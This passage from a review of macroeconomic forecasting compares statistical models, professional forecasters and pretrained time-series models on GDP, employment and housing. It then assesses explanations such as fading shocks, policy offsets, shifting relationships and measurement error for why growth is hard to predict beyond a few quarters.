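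| Chronos-2 | 0.937 | 1.011 | 1.009 | 1.015 | 1.015 | 1.017 |
| Moirai 2 (small) | 0.959 | 0.999 | 1.037 | 1.056 | 1.052 | 1.050 |
| Factor model | 0.964 | 0.967 | 1.016 | 1.018 | 1.011 | 1.023 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.919 | 0.962 | 1.028 | 1.054 | 1.043 | 1.040 |

Every model beat the AR(1) significantly for the current month, and none did so at any later horizon. Forecasts of GDP growth show a similar pattern. Chronos-2 may have had these figures in its training data, yet from one month ahead onward it was slightly less accurate than the AR(1), which has only two coefficients. Results were similar for the broader group of output and income series, which includes real consumer spending. MACROCAST's median ratio in that group rose from 0.984 at one month ahead to 0.998 at twelve.

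Monthly figures may understate how much a model could improve forecasts for a whole quarter, because much of the noise in single months averages out. Suppose the part of the AR(1)'s error that a better model removes is the same in all three months of a quarter, and the rest is noise that is independent from month to month. In the variance of three-month growth, the variance of the common part is then multiplied by nine and that of the noise by only three. The new model's 1.6 percent gain for industrial production at six months would become about 5 percent for a quarter, which is still small, and the monthly result behind it is not significant.

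Employment is the clearest case of a real gain at two quarters and beyond. For growth in nonfarm payrolls, MACROCAST had an RMSE ratio to the AR(1) of 0.747 at one month, 0.849 at six and 0.900 at twelve, equivalent to reductions in mean squared error of 44, 28 and 19 percent. The gain is significant at the 5 percent level at six months and at the 10 percent level at twelve. Chronos-2 also beat the AR(1) at six and twelve months, with ratios of 0.933 and 0.963.

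Part of this gain probably reflects a weak benchmark. Suppose half the variance of monthly job growth comes from a slow component whose correlation from one month to the next is 0.95, and the other half is noise. The correlation of growth between successive months is then 0.475. An AR(1) iterated forward six months predicts that 0.475⁶, or about 1 percent, of the latest gap from the average will remain, although the true correlation at that distance is 0.37. Regressing growth directly on growth six months earlier would lower the RMSE by 7 percent, and using all past months efficiently would lower it by about 10 percent. The new model's 15 percent gain is larger than either figure, so the weak benchmark may not explain all of it. Still, earlier tests had shown that employment was predictable a year ahead in years when output was not.

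The study's largest gains were in housing. Chronos-2's median ratio for housing starts and building permits fell from 0.884 at one month to 0.762 at twelve. The study tests these series as log levels, but output as a growth rate. A level that returns slowly to normal is much easier to predict than its monthly change, so the housing result is weak evidence about forecasts of growth.

The timing of MACROCAST's gains also fits the earlier evidence. For employment, unemployment and the federal funds rate, its gains over the AR(1) were largest around the 2001 recession and especially the financial crisis. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the calm mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019. For industrial production, neither method had a lasting advantage in any period.

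The design prevents leakage through the data but doesn't remove all hindsight. Carriero and his co-authors acknowledge that they took the list of excluded series and the data transformations from work based on the full revised sample. They also chose the network and the kinds of artificial series during the 2020s, when they already knew that the forecast period included a financial crisis. They kept the settings for the simulated histories fixed instead of tuning them, which limits how much hindsight could have helped.

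### GDP growth in New Zealand

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, a 2025 study by three researchers at Massey University, tested Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai on New Zealand's year-on-year GDP growth. Using only past values of that series, each model forecast growth one quarter ahead for 101 quarters, from the third quarter of 1999 to the third quarter of 2024.

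The table gives RMSEs in percentage points. "Persistence" is the no-change rule, and the ARIMA model is re-selected automatically as data arrive. The last row is the RMSE of persistence multiplied by 0.71. This is the ratio calculated earlier for a forecaster with no skill who adds up the published quarters and assumes average growth for the rest.

| Model | 1999–2024 | 2017–19 | 2020–22 | 2023–24 |
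|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 3.08 | 0.50 | 8.54 | 1.12 |
| ARIMA | 3.03 | 0.45 | 8.35 | 1.96 |
| TimeGPT | 2.80 | 0.51 | 7.30 | 3.03 |
| Chronos (base) | 2.26 | 0.55 | 5.98 | 1.27 |
| Moirai (base) | 1.04 | 0.29 | 2.83 | 0.62 |
| Published quarters plus average, in theory | 2.18 | 0.35 | 6.04 | 0.79 |

Chronos's RMSE was 27 percent lower than that of persistence over the full period, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The no-skill rule would have reduced RMSE slightly more. Chronos's only inputs were year-on-year rates, but a long enough series of them shows which unusual quarter is about to drop out of the calculation. Its advantage may therefore come entirely from how year-on-year rates are calculated.

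Moirai's RMSE over the full period was a third of persistence's (p = 0.037) and less than half that of the no-skill rule. The rule's only error is the new quarter's departure from average growth. To beat it by that much, Moirai would have had to predict about 77 percent of the variance of quarterly growth from past GDP alone. Estimates for the United States put the share that past GDP can predict below 20 percent, and the correlation between successive growth rates is very weak in most countries. Most of the squared error also came from the pandemic years, and earlier GDP figures gave no sign of the collapse of spring 2020.

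The most likely explanation is that the model's training data contained information about the outcomes. Moirai's training collection includes economic and financial data, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, after most of the quarters in the test. The Massey researchers acknowledge that the models may have been trained on the series used to test them. Misaligning forecasts with outcomes could produce a similar result. The real-time test on US data adds to the doubt, because a small version of Moirai 2 did worse than an AR(1) at forecasting industrial production three or more months ahead.

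The same study compared Moirai with two of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's models on quarterly growth between 2009 and early 2019. Moirai's RMSE was 0.27 points, compared with 0.49 for the Reserve Bank's gradient boosting model and 0.63 for its factor model. The study reports that these differences were not statistically significant, but its p-values compare each model with an ARIMA model, not with Moirai. The comparison is also uneven because the Reserve Bank made its forecasts in real time, whereas Moirai could have learned from later data. Without such an advantage, it would be surprising for a model given only past GDP to have less than a third of the mean squared error of one that used hundreds of indicators.

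Even a clean version of this test would not measure accuracy two or more quarters ahead, because the study scores only forecasts for the first quarter after the last published one. At that point three of the four quarterly rates in its target are already known, whereas none are known for a forecast a year ahead.

### Comparisons with Bayesian models

Before building their own model, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024) compared several existing pretrained models with Bayesian VARs, factor models, neural networks and regression trees on the same large set of US monthly series. Despite the paper's title, *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, the models they tested forecast numerical series and do not read text. According to *MACROCAST*, a hybrid of econometric and pretrained models consistently improved on either type alone, while further training of the large models on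 macroeconomic series helped little.

According to *MACROCAST*, Pablo Guerron-Quintana and two co-authors (2026) judged Chronos-2 more favourably. They compared it with Bayesian VARs on small, medium and large sets of US series and found it more accurate on average, especially in crises. Training it further on a short macroeconomic sample made its forecasts worse for most variables and horizons, which they attributed to overfitting.

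A Bayesian VAR is a weaker benchmark than it may seem. In the real-time test, its median RMSE at twelve months was 2.9 percent above that of an AR(1), so a forecaster who only matched the AR(1) would have beaten it. The pretrained models' advantage in crises is also hard to interpret, because a model released in 2025 may have been trained on data from the financial crisis and the pandemic, while a VAR estimated on earlier years was not.

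*Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the model was about as accurate as standard statistical methods when it forecast each component of German consumer prices separately for 2021 to 2025. It improved significantly when it forecast related components together. Information from similar series can evidently help, but the gain may not carry over to output growth, which is less persistent than inflation.

### Language models and simulated economies

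A large language model can use information that purely numerical models lack, such as news reports, policy announcements and company statements, so the low persistence of GDP growth does not set an upper limit on its accuracy. However, professional forecasters have the same kinds of information and have gained little from it beyond the next quarter.

Leakage is a greater problem for language models than for numerical ones because their training text includes years of commentary explaining the growth figures as well as the figures themselves. Telling a model to answer as if it were January 2008 does not remove what it has learned about that autumn. *MACROCAST* reports that Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici found in 2024 that a language model's inflation forecasts had lower mean squared errors than the SPF at most horizons, but it counts their approach among those that do not rule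 out leakage. Their result also concerns inflation, so it does not show that language models can forecast real growth.

The safest test uses only quarters after the end of the training data, but these accumulate slowly. By the power formula given earlier, a forecast that predicts 12 percent of the variance of growth needs about 45 quarters to have an 80 percent chance of passing a regression test at the 5 percent level. Even a forecast that predicts 30 percent needs about 14 quarters, or three and a half years. Developers usually replace a model well before then. Testing it on many countries at once would help, but recessions often strike several economies together, so each extra country adds less information than it would if its growth were independent of the others'.

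A different approach uses AI to simulate the economy. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) train artificial households to behave like those in survey data and place them in a model based on economic theory. The simulation's one-year forecast for 2024 came within 0.8 percent of actual output, which means an error of up to about 0.8 percentage points in growth. This is similar to the average error The Economist found for forecasts made 12 months before the end of the year. However, the result is a single forecast for a year without a recession, and Mi and colleagues report that abrupt turning points such as 2020 were harder to predict.

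*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) simulates about 2,000 workers and the firms they form, using a table of the flows between 64 industries. Its one-year-ahead forecasts of Austrian growth missed by an average of 1.22 percentage points from 2011 to 2019, and by 0.42 points in the five of those years that Jaraiz classes as free of crisis. He compares the lower figure with 0.48 points for the best professional forecaster. But a forecaster does not know in advance which years will be free of crisis, and leaving out the unusual years would also make a constant forecast look better. The same method overpredicted growth by an average of 3.7 points in Germany and 2.8 points in France.

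## Explanations for the limit, and how well each fits

Linear regressions, structural models, professional panels and neural networks all lose most of their advantage over the average at about the same horizon, which suggests that the cause lies partly in the economy itself. There are three common explanations of this kind: shocks to growth fade quickly, central banks offset the slumps and booms they can foresee, and rare disasters account for most of the forecast error. Other explanations concern data and methods, the only limits that better work could relax. Relationships between economic series shift, official figures contain errors, and forecasters react slowly to news or deliberately publish something other than their best estimate.

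An explanation has to account for how quickly forecasters lose their advantage over a prediction of average growth as the horizon lengthens. Explaining why their errors are large isn't enough, because predicting average growth also produces large errors.

### Shocks that fade quickly

Growth in any quarter is its average plus a new shock and whatever remains of earlier ones:

g(t) = m + e(t) + ψ₁e(t−1) + ψ₂e(t−2) + …

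Economists call the spread of a shock into later quarters propagation, and the ψ weights measure it. A forecast for s quarters after the last published one can use only the shocks that had already happened, so the predictable share is

(ψₛ² + ψₛ₊₁² + …) / (1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + …)

In the AR(1) with φ = 0.35, the weights are 0.35, 0.12, 0.04 and so on. About 65 percent of a shock's eventual effect on the level of GDP arrives in the quarter of the shock, 88 percent by the end of the next quarter, and 96 percent by the end of the quarter after that. A shock can therefore lower GDP permanently but barely help forecast growth three quarters later, because nearly all of the fall has happened by then. If each shock instead raised growth by the same amount for four quarters, the predictable share would be 75 percent at h = 0, 50 percent at h = 1 and 25 percent at h = 2.

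If propagation is this weak, forecasters with different data and methods should end up near the average at the same horizon and make similar errors. The highly correlated errors of the main US forecasters support this. Weak propagation in growth is also compatible with good unemployment forecasts, because a shock that raises unemployment in one quarter can leave it high for a year. The SPF's record shows this contrast between growth and unemployment forecasts.

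This explanation comes close to restating the finding, because it leaves open why growth has a short memory. The reason might be economic policy. The length of that memory can also change, since forecasters did much better before the mid-1980s.

Growth might also depend on shocks that do not show up in a country's own past. Garratt, Lee and Shields (2015), in *Forecasting Global Recessions in a GVAR Model of Actual and Expected Output*, modelled 29 economies together, using survey expectations as well as output. The surveys and the links between countries both considerably improved their nowcasts and forecasts. In related work on the G7, they traced about half of the lasting movements in output to global influences. A slump abroad could therefore give some warning of a slump at home. But professional forecasters already follow foreign economies closely, with little benefit beyond the next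 quarter or two.

### Policy that offsets what forecasters can foresee

Suppose a central bank can foresee a deviation x in next year's growth, while e is a surprise. If the bank could add p to growth, it would set p = −x:

growth without policy = m + x + e

growth with policy = m + x + e + p = m + e

If x has a variance of 3 and e has a variance of 5, the predictable share without policy is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. If the bank offsets x completely, the share falls to zero. If it offsets 80 percent of x, the remainder has a variance of only 0.12 and the predictable share is 2.3 percent. An indicator that used to predict slumps would stop predicting growth once the bank reacted to it, even if the underlying danger had not changed.

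Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, use this argument to defend structural models. They compared a well-known structural model with a Bayesian VAR and the Greenbook, using forecasts made from 1992 to 2004. In a regression of actual growth on the Greenbook forecast, the forecast explained 13 percent of the variation in the current quarter, 1 percent in the next, and at most 2 percent in any of the four after that. The structural model implies that strong monetary policy should undo predictable fluctuations, especially in inflation. Correct and incorrect models would then both forecast badly, so Edge and Gürkaynak conclude that forecasting ability in calm years is a poor test of a model.

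Some of their results support the policy argument, since a successful offset should leave interest rates predictable and growth unpredictable. The Bayesian VAR explained 16 to 18 percent of the variation in interest rate changes one to five quarters after the current one, but at most 1 percent of the variation in growth. In a published comment on the paper, Christopher Sims argued that the structural model had correctly captured both the Fed's reactions and their stabilising effect.

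If the policy argument is right, the predictable part of growth should have shrunk as the economy became calmer, while the surprises stayed the same size. The Greenbook results of D'Agostino and colleagues allow a rough check. For growth over four quarters, the staff's mean squared error fell from about 5.5 before 1985 to 1.8 afterwards. The gap between the average's mean squared error and the staff's fell from 7.6 to 0.2. About two-thirds of the total decline in the average's error therefore came from the predictable part, which fits the policy argument, and a third came from smaller surprises. The distinction matters because, as D'Agostino and colleagues note, if luck alone calmed the economy, nothing prevents a return to the conditions of the 1970s.

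However, the argument applies most directly to the output gap, the difference between GDP and its sustainable level, and Edge and Gürkaynak concede that an unpredictable gap need not mean unpredictable growth. In fact it can mean the opposite. If policy makes each quarter's gap an independent surprise and sustainable output grows steadily, then

g(t) = m + e(t) − e(t−1)

If policy closed each gap between actual and sustainable output within a quarter, leaving only new random gaps, a strong quarter of growth would tend to precede a weak one. The correlation between successive growth rates would be −0.5, and last quarter's gap would predict half the variance of growth in the current quarter. Random shocks to sustainable output would bring the correlation closer to zero but could not make it positive. US estimates are weakly positive, so slumps and booms evidently persist a little despite policy.

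Timing is another difficulty, because monetary policy usually takes a year or more to have its full effect on output. In a simulation that Ricardo Reis ran for his comment on the same paper, the Fed's rate cuts after the attacks of September 2001 supported growth through most of 2002 and 2003. If news arrived in March that growth would be weak in the autumn, the Fed could do little about it in time, so forecasters should be able to predict the weakness. They rarely can, which means policy is a better explanation for why forecasts fail a year ahead than for why they fail two quarters ahead.

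Reis also objected that the structural model's errors from 2008 to 2010 were large and persistent, which successful stabilisation should have prevented. One reply is that the Fed had cut its interest rate almost to zero by the end of 2008 and could go no further. If that explains the errors, growth should be easier to predict wherever policy cannot respond. Japan's short-term interest rates were near zero for most of 1996 to 2016, yet private forecasts of its growth were informative only one quarter beyond the current one. Germany, France and Italy share a central bank, which cannot offset slumps in each of them separately. Forecasts for these three countries were informative further ahead than those for most countries with their own central bank on Breitung and Knüppel's regression test, but not on the squared-error test.

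The predictability of unemployment is also evidence against a complete offset. The Fed has a mandate to support employment, so it should have offset foreseeable rises in unemployment, yet SPF forecasts still predicted unemployment a year ahead.

### Rare disasters

Squaring forecast errors gives great weight to the large misses in deep recessions, and forecasters have few past recessions to learn from. The United States has had about a dozen since 1947, with causes as different as oil prices, high interest rates, a housing collapse and a pandemic.

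An and colleagues count both missed recessions and false alarms in private forecasts. The table also shows the share of recession predictions that were correct.

| Forecast made in | Recessions predicted, of 153 | False alarms, of 1,153 other years | Predictions that were right | Average error in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | −5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | −4.8 points |
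| April of the year | 84 | 27 | 76% | −2.0 points |
| October of the year | 118 | 33 | 78% | −0.4 points |

An average error of 5.9 points in the 12 percent of years with recessions adds about 4.0 to the mean squared error over all years. An error of 2.1 points in each of the remaining years would add about the same. Recessions therefore account for much of the large error in year-ahead forecasts.

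Rare disasters explain less of why forecasts fail to beat the average. Suppose growth has a variance of 4.5 in ordinary times, of which a forecaster can predict 20 percent. A 1 percent chance each quarter of a collapse that lowers annualised growth by 30 percentage points would add about 8.9 to the variance and reduce the predictable share to 7 percent. Disasters can therefore hide forecasting skill, but the skill should be visible in samples without a disaster. It was not visible beyond the current quarter in the United States from 1992 to 2001, a decade with only a mild recession.

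Rarity is also a weak explanation for why forecasters miss ordinary recessions, which are fairly common. When An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, forecasters' record was much the same. In boom years, even the December forecast was typically about 1.5 percentage points too low.

### Relationships that shift

Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that the main cause of serious forecast failure is a shift in a series' average, which leaves a model pulling its forecasts back to a level that no longer applies. If average growth falls by δ and an AR(1) keeps its old coefficients, its forecast s quarters after the last published one is too high by

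δ × (1 − φˢ)

With φ = 0.35, a fall of one point in average growth makes the model's forecast 0.65 points too high for the current quarter, 0.88 for the next and 0.96 for the one after. The constant-growth benchmark based on the old average is one point too high at every horizon, so the shift increases its error at least as much as the model's. Such a shift can explain large errors and why a model loses to a benchmark that adapts faster, such as a ten-year rolling average, but not why a model fails to beat the average of the same past data.

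A change in the link between growth and a predictor does more damage. Suppose the model expects growth to deviate from its average by βx, where x is an indicator with a variance of 1, but the true deviation is now β′x plus a surprise. Compared with forecasting the average, the model's mean squared error changes by

β² − 2ββ′

The model beats the average only if β′ is more than half of β. A forecaster who keeps the old coefficient therefore gains nothing over the average once the relationship has lost half its strength. If the relationship disappears, the model adds as much squared error as it used to remove.

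The US term spread roughly followed this pattern. In Stock and Watson's results, adding it to an autoregression lowered the mean squared error by about 5.3 squared points in 1971–84 and raised it by about 2.6 in 1985–99. The loss may have been smaller than the earlier gain because they re-estimated the model as data arrived, which would have gradually lowered the spread's coefficient.

Economic theory gives some reason to expect such changes. The usual explanation for why the term spread predicts growth is that tight monetary policy raises short-term interest rates above long-term ones and then slows the economy. According to Stock and Watson, Frank Smets and Kostas Tsatsaronis showed in 1997 that the spread's predictive power can change when the central bank's behavior or the kinds of shocks change. In 1989 one economist used the spread to predict an imminent US recession, and another used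 it to predict slower but still positive growth. A recession began in July 1990. Interest in asset prices had grown partly because earlier predictors, such as the money supply, had become unreliable in the 1970s and early 1980s.

If the relationships between economic series shift over time, indicators should forecast well in one period and poorly in the next, which is what Stock and Watson found. Models that rely on many links between series should also lose the most accuracy, as they did after 1985. D'Agostino and colleagues concluded that the links between series had changed more than the persistence of each series. Central bank policy could be one cause of those changes, so the two explanations overlap.

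Forecasters can relax this limit a little by using rolling data windows or taking the median of many forecasts. But they cannot adapt quickly, because shifts are hard to see. If quarterly growth has a variance of 4.5 and no persistence, a one-point fall in its average takes 18 quarters of new data to reach two standard errors. With persistence of φ = 0.35, it takes 37 quarters, or more than nine years.

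Even so, instability seems unlikely to be the main cause. If stable periods contained strong relationships, forecasters should have found new ones in the two calm decades after 1985, but they found few that predicted output.

### Errors in the GDP figures

Official growth rates contain errors, and nobody can predict the part of a figure that is pure noise. Suppose

measured growth = true growth + v

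where v is unrelated both to true growth and to everything the forecaster knows. Let λ be the share of the variance of measured growth that comes from v. A forecaster who predicted true growth perfectly would still miss by v, so the predictable share of measured growth cannot exceed

1 − λ

More generally, it equals 1 − λ times the predictable share of true growth.

The size of revisions gives a rough idea of λ. Sims says revisions are of the same order of magnitude as forecast errors, and BEA's figures support him. An average absolute revision of 1.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 if revisions are roughly normally distributed. The table treats all revisions as noise and compares their variance with growth variances of 4.5, as in the calm 1990s, and 15, roughly as in 1974–91.

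| Revision | Average size | Variance | λ in calm years | λ in turbulent years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance to second estimate | 0.5 points | 0.4 | 9% | 3% |
| Advance to latest estimate | 1.2 points | 2.3 | 50% | 15% |

In calm years, errors in the first estimates could make as much as half of the variance unpredictable. The true share is probably lower, because many revisions don't correct noise. If BEA's first estimate is the best guess from incomplete data, later revisions add new information, and the first estimate varies less than the final one. In that case, forecasters who can't predict the revisions face a similar limit when they forecast the final figures instead of the first ones.

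Measurement error still cannot explain why growth becomes less predictable at longer horizons, because it reduces the predictable share by the same proportion at every h. If forecasters could predict 40, 10 and 2 percent of true growth at successive horizons, λ = 0.3 would lower these shares to 28, 7 and 1.4 percent. Noise also makes growth look less persistent than it is, but correcting for that changes little. With λ = 0.3, a measured correlation of 0.35 between successive quarters implies a true φ of 0.5. Even with perfect data, the predictable share would then be only 1.6 percent at h = 2.

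Statistical agencies could relax this limit by collecting better source data sooner. This would mainly improve estimates of the current quarter, because little of the variation in growth further ahead is predictable.

### Slow or shaded forecasts

Suppose that each quarter a fraction r of forecasters repeat their previous forecast while the rest report the best one available. Then

consensus = (1 − r) × best forecast + r × previous consensus

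and rearranging gives

best forecast − consensus = r / (1 − r) × (consensus − previous consensus)

If r is 0.3 and the consensus rises by 0.7 points, the best forecast is 0.3 points above the new consensus, so revisions predict forecast errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) built a test on this relation in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* and found pervasive evidence of slow adjustment in US and international forecasts, including professional ones.

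The consensus can react slowly even if every forecaster is rational. If forecasters all see the same old public estimate, and each has a private one that is equally reliable, with independent errors, each sensibly gives both a weight of one half. Averaging the forecasts over a large panel cancels the private errors but leaves half the error in the public estimate. An outsider would do better by moving the consensus further from the public estimate. Crowe (2010), in *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, found this pattern in growth forecasts for many countries. A simple adjustment reduced forecast errors by 5 percent.

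If Crowe's figure refers to root mean squared errors, the mean squared error falls by about 10 percent. That gain is worth having, but it would not make a forecast with an MSE ratio of 1.2 useful. Statistical models also provide strong evidence against slowness as the main cause. They use each new figure as soon as it arrives, with no reluctance to revise earlier forecasts, yet they do no better than professionals two or more quarters ahead.

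Forecasters may also deliberately bias their forecasts. An and colleagues suggest that being wrong about a recession may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than being right would help it, which encourages forecasters to stay close to the consensus. But David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum reported in 1999 that the forecasters with the most to gain from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus.

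At long horizons the best forecast is close to average growth, so forecasts near the average are not evidence of herding. The slope in a regression of actual growth on the forecast is more informative. If forecasters stayed too close to the average, the slope would be above 1, and moving their forecasts further from the average would make them more accurate. In Edge and Gürkaynak's results, the staff's Greenbook forecasts moved too much, with slopes of 0.64 for the current quarter, 0.26 for the next and just below zero for the two after that.

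Incentives also don't explain well why official and private forecasts are similar, since a bank's economist and an IMF official face different rewards. An and colleagues think the missed booms partly support the explanation that forecasters lack information, but also suggest that forecasters are reluctant to absorb news, good or bad. The missed booms are weaker evidence than they seem, because a year counts as a boom only if growth turned out unusually high, and even the best possible forecasts will, on average, be too low for years selected this way.

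### Why current-quarter forecasts work

By the middle of a quarter, part of its growth has already happened. Quarterly growth weights monthly growth rates much as calendar-year growth weights quarterly ones:

quarterly growth ≈ (1×M2 + 2×M3 of the previous quarter + 3×M1 + 2×M2 + 1×M3 of the current quarter) / 3

where M1 is growth in a quarter's first month, and so on. The squared weights are 1, 4, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 19. If monthly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the months already over settle the following shares of the variance.

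| Monthly output known up to | Current quarter (h = 0) | Next quarter (h = 1) | Quarter after (h = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the previous quarter | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| First month of the quarter | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| Second month | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Third month | 100% | 26% | 0% |

This arithmetic alone makes forecasts much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. It also gives a small advantage at h = 1 to forecasters who reply late in the quarter, as the Consensus Economics panels do.

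BEA does not publish monthly GDP, so forecasters have to infer it from employment, retail sales and industrial production. SPF panelists have labour-market data for only the first month of the quarter, so they can remove at most 74 percent of the variance in the quarter's growth. If the autoregression in Stark's test removed 12 percent of the variance, the panel, which cut the remainder by 35 percent, removed about 43 percent in total, a little over half of the maximum.

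Most of the limits on longer forecasts don't apply to nowcasts. Propagation hardly matters, because the shocks have already shown up in the data, and it is too late for policy to offset them. A disaster is visible once it starts, as the pandemic was by May 2020. The link between monthly and quarterly output is largely a matter of accounting, so it is more stable than the link between interest rates and growth.

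Nowcasters can predict some of the measurement error because BEA builds its first estimate partly from the same monthly reports they follow. An error in those reports affects both the estimate and the nowcasts, so λ is no longer a strict ceiling. This may be why the SPF's advantage fell from 35 to 17 percent when Stark used later data.

Edge and Gürkaynak's account of forecasts during the financial crisis shows the value of monthly data. Four quarters ahead, the structural model and the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters gave similar forecasts and missed the recession. At shorter horizons, the Blue Chip forecasts generally did better, especially for the current quarter. They improved within the quarter as monthly data arrived, while the only new data for the structural model and the VAR were revisions to earlier quarters.

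### Forecasts of risk

A point forecast gives only the centre of the range of possible outcomes, and the width of that range may be more predictable. Suppose average growth is always 3 percent, but its standard deviation is 1.5 points in safe times and 3 points in dangerous ones. No point forecast can beat a constant 3 percent. But a forecaster who can tell safe times from dangerous ones knows that growth has a 5 percent chance of falling below about 0.5 percent in safe times and below about −1.9 percent in dangerous ones. Economists call this threshold growth-at-risk.

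Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone found in 2019 that when US financial conditions tightened, the possible bad outcomes for growth over the following quarter and year became much worse, while the good outcomes hardly changed. If so, financial conditions carry information about the risk of weak growth that point forecasts miss.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In a 2020 study of 13 advanced economies, Mikkel Plagborg-Møller, Lucrezia Reichlin, Giovanni Ricco and Thomas Hasenzagl concluded that nothing reliably predicted any feature of growth's distribution except its average. Financial data added little predictive information beyond measures of real activity. The lower limit of a forecast range also falls whenever the central forecast falls, so a growth-at-risk model has to forecast better than one in which only the average changes.

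There are few extreme quarters for testing such models. In 60 years of data, growth should fall below a correctly estimated 5th percentile about twelve times, mostly in a handful of recessions.

In a related approach, Garratt and colleagues estimate the probability of a recession by simulating many future paths for output and taking the share that contain one. They compare models by how well an investor would have done betting on recessions with each model's probabilities. Survey data and links between countries both improved the results. Garratt and colleagues argue that forecasters should publish such probabilities instead of simple point forecasts.

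Forecasters also seem to know something about recession risk. An and colleagues found that the few recession forecasts made in April of the year before were right about three times as often as recessions normally occur. With so few cases, this could partly be luck, and some of the recessions may already have begun when they were forecast.

### Comparing the explanations

Weak propagation fits the widest range of evidence, but policy probably accounts for some of it. Fixing the problems that forecasters can address would mostly improve forecasts only slightly or only at the shortest horizons.

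| Reason | What it predicts | Fit with the evidence | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks fade quickly | All methods approach the average within a few quarters | Good, but does not explain why shocks fade | None, unless new data reveal shocks earlier |
| Policy offsets foreseeable deviations | Predictable interest rates, unpredictable growth | Fair a year ahead, poor two quarters ahead | None for forecasters |
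| Rare disasters | Large errors in crises, skill in calm years | Good for crises, poor for calm years | Little |
| Relationships shift | Predictors succeed in one period and fail in the next | Good for models, weaker for professionals | Some, by combining forecasts and adapting faster |
| GDP figures contain errors | Lower accuracy in the same proportion at every horizon | Good for the current quarter, cannot explain the horizon | Some, through better source data |
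| Forecasters are slow or shade their numbers | Revisions predict errors, and models beat professionals | Good on revisions, poor on models | About 5 percent smaller errors in Crowe's test |
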